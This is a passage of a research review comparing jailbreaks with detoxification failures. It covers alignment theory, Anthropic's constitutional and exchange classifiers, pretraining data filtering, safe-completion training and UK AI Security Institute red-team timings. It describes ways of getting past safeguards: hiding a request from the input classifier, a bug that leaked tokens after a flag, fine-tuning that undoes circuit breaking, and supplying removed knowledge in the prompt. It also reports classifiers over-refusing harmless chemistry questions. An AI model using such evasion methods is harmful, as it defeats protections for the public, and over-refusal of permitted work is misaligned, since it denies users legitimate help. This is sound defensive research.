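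Suppose n is 1,001, a is 0 and ε is 0.05. Then Φ is about 0.94, and with g = 1 the attacker succeeds at least 94% of the time. With g = 10 the guarantee falls to 43%, and with g = 20 the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing. The theorem is therefore useful only if training fails to concentrate models deep inside the safe region, and refusal training tries to concentrate them there. Su and colleagues argue that training is bound to fall short because there are many ways to write a harmful answer and few human-written refusals. The near-identical refusals of Llama 2 and Gemma are consistent with that argument, but a model can put almost all its probability on a handful of refusals, so the number of possible answers does not show whether training must fall short.

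The argument also assumes that safety training leaves harmful answers possible, so it takes claim 1 as a premise, as Wolf and colleagues' theorem does. Su and colleagues support this premise by arguing that RLHF's KL penalty limits divergence from the earlier model on harmful prompts as well as harmless ones. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) works out the best trade-off between reward and this divergence, but an optimal average reward would not rule out a bad answer to one unusual prompt.

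Su and colleagues propose changing the comparison. For a harmful prompt, the penalty compares the new model's answers with those the earlier model gives to a safer version of the prompt. They made the safer version by putting a sentence in front that asks for an ethical response, and left harmless prompts alone. In symbols, the objective changes from

minimize −E[r(x, e)] + β × KL(p_new(· | x) ‖ p_ref(· | x))

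to the same expression with p_ref(· | x_safe) in the last term when x is harmful. Here e is the model's answer and E the average. The other symbols, including β, mean what they did in the formula for preference training.

They tested a DPO version of this change. Across ten kinds of attack and plain harmful requests, the average attack success rate on one benchmark was 37.0%, down from 42.0% with ordinary DPO. On 100 requests from another benchmark, it fell from 28.4% to 20.9%. General helpfulness scores were 6.6 with the change, 6.8 without it and 6.3 before either kind of training. The gains are modest, and the model was weakly protected, still answering 23.5% of the plain requests on the first benchmark. The new reference model also assigns some probability to harmful answers, even when the prompt asks for an ethical response. In Wolf and colleagues' terms, the change lowers α but does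 not make it zero.

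## What the remedies show

The formal arguments leave open two remedies. Wolf and colleagues' main theorem does not cover a filter outside the model, and it does not apply if the model never acquired the unwanted ability, because α is then zero. By 2021, researchers had tried both remedies against toxic text. If jailbreaks and detoxification failures have the same cause, both should also help with chat models.

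If a remedy for toxic output also worked against jailbreaks, that would be only partial evidence that the two problems share a cause. A filter blocks bad text whatever made the model write it, so it could work on two unrelated problems. A remedy that works on one problem and fails on the other is more informative.

### Filters around the model

An output filter was the strongest single intervention that Welbl and colleagues tested in 2021. Filtering a chat model is harder because answers are long and users expect to see them as the model writes them. Judging harm can also take expert knowledge, and some users will try to get past the filter.

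Anthropic's version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), starts from a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. The list for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and restricts advice on purifying controlled chemicals. A model without safety training wrote questions and answers for each category. The researchers then varied these examples, for instance by translating them or adding known jailbreak techniques, and fine-tuned two classifiers on the results. The input classifier checks the user's message. The output classifier estimates after every token how likely the whole answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

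Because the program cannot undo a stop, a single high estimate matters more than the average. The researchers therefore trained the output classifier on a mixture:

estimate = (1 − ω) × current score + ω × highest score so far

ω rose from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. Using the highest score alone matches how the filter works in use, but it made early training unstable because only one token in each answer affected the weights.

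Sharma and colleagues aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that work on most requests in a dangerous field. They reason that a novice trying to make a weapon needs reliable answers to many questions, so one lucky answer adds little. To test a prototype defense, they offered up to $15,000 for a strategy that got detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours trying. None of their 113 reports contained a strategy that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gave. One appeared to succeed, but it exploited a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. The prototype was impractical because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

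The paper also measures how much each layer contributed. The researchers took a random sample of prompts from the contest and ran them against four configurations:

| Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Harmlessness training | about 14% |
| Harmlessness training and input classifier | 2% |
| Harmlessness training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Harmlessness training, which includes teaching the model to refuse, stopped about one in eight of the attacks that worked on an unprotected model. The classifiers stopped nearly all the rest. The comparison is biased against the training because the contestants wrote their prompts to defeat a model that already had it. They also often changed the meaning of a question to get it past the safeguards, which is probably why even the unprotected model gave few harmful answers.

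A second system, which covered only chemical weapons, was more practical. The researchers tested it on automatically generated jailbreaks that had worked against a model without safety training. Harmlessness training alone blocked 14% of attempts, and the classifiers raised this to over 95%. On a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. In both experiments, harmlessness training alone stopped about one in seven or eight of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

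### Reading the answer together with the question

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing exposed a weakness in this design. Some attacks hid the request from the input classifier, while others produced answers that looked harmless to a classifier that could not see the question. These attacks also made the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one such attack and to 49% under another.

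Anthropic replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the question. Welbl and colleagues' filter needed only the continuation, because an insult is usually recognizable on its own. A harmful technical answer may be recognizable only when read with the question. The change supports claim 4, since even a safeguard outside the model works better when it takes the request into account.

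The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the earlier pair, so the team looked for ways to reduce it. In the next version, a small classifier screened everything and passed about 10% of traffic to a larger one. The final version replaced the small classifier with a linear probe of the protected model's internal states. The model already computes these states when it writes an answer, so the probe adds almost no compute. The system sends suspicious exchanges to an external classifier and combines its score with the probe's.

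The mistakes of the probe and the external classifier overlapped less than those of two external classifiers, and combining the probe with the classifier blocked more attacks than using either alone. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful. A developer can act on that internal signal even when the model does not refuse.

Cunningham and colleagues ran a new contest for each design, this time with eight questions. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

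| | Computing cost relative to the 2025 design | High-risk attacks found | Queries by contestants | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage screening | 28% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and external classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly uses less compute, but its advantage in robustness is less certain. At the first system's rate, the final system's 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The three newer systems together had 8 in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the first system's rate. This is better evidence that judging the whole exchange helped, although the questions, payments and protected models changed between contests.

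The last column also gives a fairer comparison than one in the paper. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but their own version of the earlier design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. Compared with that version, refusals fell by about a third.

No contestant found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Outside experts found some for the two-stage version, using automated tools and what the paper calls substantial effort. The figures therefore indicate how much work an attack takes, but do not show that attacks are impossible. They also all come from Anthropic, which sells the protected models.

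The side effects carry over from detoxification too. In Welbl and colleagues' experiment, Perspective API scored a sentence recommending a city for a gay and lesbian weekend break 0.80 for toxicity. Xu and colleagues had found similar damage to text in African-American English. The Anthropic classifiers wrongly refuse chemistry questions more often than others, and the linear probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. In each case, the filter harms people whose ordinary subject or dialect resembles what it is meant to block.

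### Removing knowledge from the training data

Filters leave the model's ability in place, so they provide little evidence about claim 1. Filtering the training data is a more direct test because it is meant to keep the ability from forming. In 2021, Welbl and colleagues discarded 78% of their documents this way, but it worked only partly on toxicity.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, discarded less than a tenth of their training data and did much better on a different target. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and tried to keep the models from learning facts related to biological weapons. As a harmless proxy for this knowledge, they used biology questions from a public benchmark, WMDP-Bio. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two words from a list of technical terms. In the last phase of training,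 a milder filter sent such documents to a classifier, which kept those it judged harmless. Filtering with this classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The filtered models scored at chance when they had to judge possible answers one at a time, and they showed no measurable loss of general knowledge. They also resisted relearning when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on up to 305 million tokens of relevant biology text over 10,000 training steps. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, typically fail within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal states when it processes harmful material. In this experiment, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to undo it.

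This counts against claim 1 as a general law. When an ability depends on specific facts that were left out of training, a prompt or a few examples may recover very little of it. This also fits the earlier evidence from model internals, because DPO and similar methods are applied only after pretraining has built the ability.

### Why a prompt can still supply the answer

A model trained on filtered data lacks the facts that were removed, but it can still use them when they appear in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about research abstracts on dual-use biology and asked each question with and without the abstract. Filtered models did well when they had the abstract, because models learn to answer from a passage by training on all kinds of text, and the filter had removed only one subject. Anyone who can find the missing knowledge, or connect the model to a search tool,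 can therefore supply it for the length of a conversation.

Claim 2 still holds here, but in a weaker form. A five-token opening could get Llama-2-7B-Chat to produce a whole harmful answer, whereas a filtered model needs the content itself in the prompt. An attacker gains less from the filtered model, because someone who already has the abstract could read it without a model. The gain may be larger when the model has to combine many documents, a case these questions did not cover.

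Circuit breaking did stop models from using the abstract, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining the two methods, although no combination they tried withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied passage. They suggest that companies that keep their weights private could benefit from a model's ability to use supplied information. Such a company could train a model without dangerous knowledge and connect it to a database of that knowledge only for users it trusts.

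*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a related approach that gives the same choice without a database. Developers can train a model so that dual-use knowledge collects in a small set of parameters, then delete those parameters from the public version.

### Finer filters and active suppression

Removing whole documents throws away harmless text and misses short harmful passages in the documents that remain. Models can learn from such short passages. GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from quotations in its English training documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) give this example in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* to explain why they filter individual tokens. Welbl and colleagues' filtered model may have learned from abusive sentences in mostly clean documents in the same way.

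Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology. They either hid medical tokens from the model or let it see them without training it to predict them. Filtering was more effective in larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent was about one-thirtieth. Models trained with token filtering also scored around chance on medical exams.

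In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to filtering. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. He and Glass had used a similar idea against malicious replies in 2019, but only on finished models. Glarou and Jaggi measured how much medical text an attacker had to use in fine-tuning before a model predicted such text as well as an unfiltered one. At about a billion parameters, the attacker needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million with suppression added. For the smallest model, with 113 million parameters, suppression only tripled the requirement.

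The figure of 0.10 million tokens is not directly comparable with the 305 million that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood, because the two teams measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical articles, which depends partly on style and common vocabulary that a model could relearn quickly. O'Brien and colleagues tested recall of particular facts, and their models were larger and their subject narrower. Even so, the comparison is a reason not to treat one measure of resistance as a general result. The 2.09 million tokens are also only about a ten-thousandth of the suppressed model's pretraining tokens, so they are a small obstacle for someone who has the data.

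Not all developers seem to have adopted such filters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data before pretraining and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that developers share filters for content such as bioweapon protocols, since no developer benefits from having it in a training corpus.

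### When toxic data helps

Removing toxic text from training data may be the wrong approach to toxicity. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) built on Lee and colleagues' finding that DPO bypasses toxicity in GPT-2 without removing it. They reasoned that if later training can only bypass a model's ability to produce toxic text, a model with a clearer internal representation of toxicity might be easier to steer away from it.

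Researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open language model, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways of detoxifying each version. One of these, steering, shifted the activity of 30 attention heads away from toxicity while the model was writing. The table gives the average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, of the models' continuations of openings from RealToxicityPrompts. It also gives the loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

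| | Clean data: toxicity | Clean data: loss | 10% 4chan: toxicity | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 31.2 | 2.60 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 31.0 | 2.62 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 2.63 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 20.4 | 2.72 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 2.88 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| DPO | 29.7 | 2.71 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Adding 4chan data made the untreated model more toxic, but every treated version was less toxic than the clean model given the same treatment. The DPO result is the most persuasive because the two models had almost the same loss. For steering, some of the advantage comes from doing more damage to the model's language. The 4chan model under medium steering and the clean model under strong steering had about the same loss and about the same toxicity (14.3 and 13.3). On the ToxiGen prompts, however, the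 4chan model was clearly less toxic at that loss (8.2 against 19.8). The effect was strongest when toxic data made up around 10% of the training data, and it weakened when the share was too high.

Li and colleagues trace the benefit to the model's internal states. Linear probes detected toxicity more accurately in a model trained with 4chan data. In a small artificial model, they found that a pattern rare in the training data shares its internal direction with unrelated patterns, so pushing the model away from the rare pattern would disturb the others.

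They also ran the 2023 search for optimized strings on 200 harmful requests. With strong steering against toxicity, the attack success rate fell from 80% to 46% for the clean model and from 82% to 38.5% for the 4chan model. This doesn't prove that a detoxification method protects against jailbreaks, because these small models apparently had no refusal training to get around, and the strong steering also made the 4chan model much worse at ordinary text. The gap between the two steered models is 15 requests out of 200, which could be chance.

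O'Brien and colleagues suggest how to reconcile this with their own results. They distinguish knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small number of documents, from propensities such as being abusive or trying to comply with harmful requests. A model can be abusive without knowing anything rare, so a filter cannot easily prevent abuse, and some exposure to it may teach the model what to avoid. When they tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for harmful content, those models were not consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour. The distinction is their speculation, but Rathi and Radford's results support it. Studies of toxicity had found that filtering could make a model harder to align on toxic prompts, but Rathi and Radford's models without medical knowledge learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one.

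Data filtering carries over unevenly. It partly worked against toxicity and looks more effective against the specialist knowledge that makes some jailbreaks dangerous, but it should help much less with a chat model's willingness to comply. This is one reason not to treat the two problems as one, since the unwanted ability in 2020 was mostly a way of talking, while the one that worries developers now is often knowledge.

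### Grading the answer instead of the request

OpenAI introduced a new policy on wrongdoing with safe completions, the output-based safety training behind GPT-5. Under the earlier policy, a model refused any request for instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new one, it may answer unless doing so would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, it may describe in general terms how car thieves operate, but may not give a usable procedure.

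Yuan and colleagues calculate the reward by multiplying a helpfulness score h by a safety score s. Suppose a user asks how to fire a pyrotechnic charge remotely. A complete set of specifications might score h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that points to safety standards and licensed professionals might score h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6. Adding the scores would give the dangerous answer 1.0 and the refusal 1.1, which are nearly the same reward.

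Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal well or offering a safer alternative, so the model can receive a reward even when it refuses.

OpenAI also checked its automatic grades against human judgement. Reviewers compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without knowing which model had written them. In the controlled comparison, where only the safety training differed, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe and 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30% of the time, and the rest were ties. The automatic grading partly builds in a helpfulness gap because it gives flat refusals the lowest score, but the human reviewers were not bound by that scale.

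Failures also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 42.7% of the unsafe answers from o3 posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. These models differ in many ways besides their safety training, so the figures do not isolate the method's effect. In the controlled comparison, the new method produced slightly more unsafe answers to openly malicious requests about wrongdoing, though Yuan and colleagues think these answers were mostly of low severity.

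The method weakens claim 4 in one respect, because it shows that training a chat model doesn't require a binary decision about the request. Grading the text makes the training more like detoxification. SafeSteer, an earlier system that *ALTSTEER* describes, is closer still, because it shifts a model's internal state towards safe content while the model writes, much as PPLM did.

Safe-completion training scores answers for safety and helpfulness, and both scores depend on the prompt as well as the answer. Toxicity scores in the benchmarks of 2020 depended only on the continuation. Safe-completions also replace a yes-or-no decision about whether to answer with a judgement about how much to tell the person asking, which no detoxified model had to learn.

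In principle, grading the answer should help against jailbreaks that disguise the user's purpose, because the disguise does not change what the answer contains. But Yuan and colleagues' prompts came from ordinary ChatGPT use, so their results show how the models handle unclear requests, not how they withstand a determined attacker. The reward also depends on answers the model writes itself, so the method may leave the gap that Qi and colleagues found in refusal training, which gives models too little practice in recovering from a harmful opening.

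### How much effort jailbreaks take now

The best independent evidence on deployed systems comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested leading models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarizes two years of this work. According to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

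Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the Institute's team of attackers, gave similar figures: the time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours in six months. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, and capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes the improvement to the companies' effort and investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training for robustness.

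Davies's figures do not separate the effect of the classifiers from that of the training, but two of his comparisons offer clues. On a single model, getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, while getting other kinds of harmful answer took about ten minutes. General refusal training should cover both, so the difference probably comes from safeguards aimed at biology, which could be classifiers like Anthropic's, which cover only a few kinds of weapon, or additional training on the same subjects. Davies also found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. This is consistent with safeguards outside the model being important, because anyone who runs an open model can leave the classifier out, but it could also reflect weaker safety training in the open models.

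Sharma and colleagues' test is the only one of these that isolates the effect of the layers around the model, and in it the classifiers provided nearly all the protection. The test covers one company's model, and its attacks predate the paper's publication in January 2025. Together with the Institute's results, it suggests that much of the recent gain comes from these layers and from concentrating on a few dangerous subjects. The evidence that refusal training has improved in general is much weaker.

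The layers are not a permanent solution either. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking advice from the newest version of ChatGPT. The team passes its findings to the companies, which try to fix the weaknesses, so each of these times describes a system only as it was when tested.
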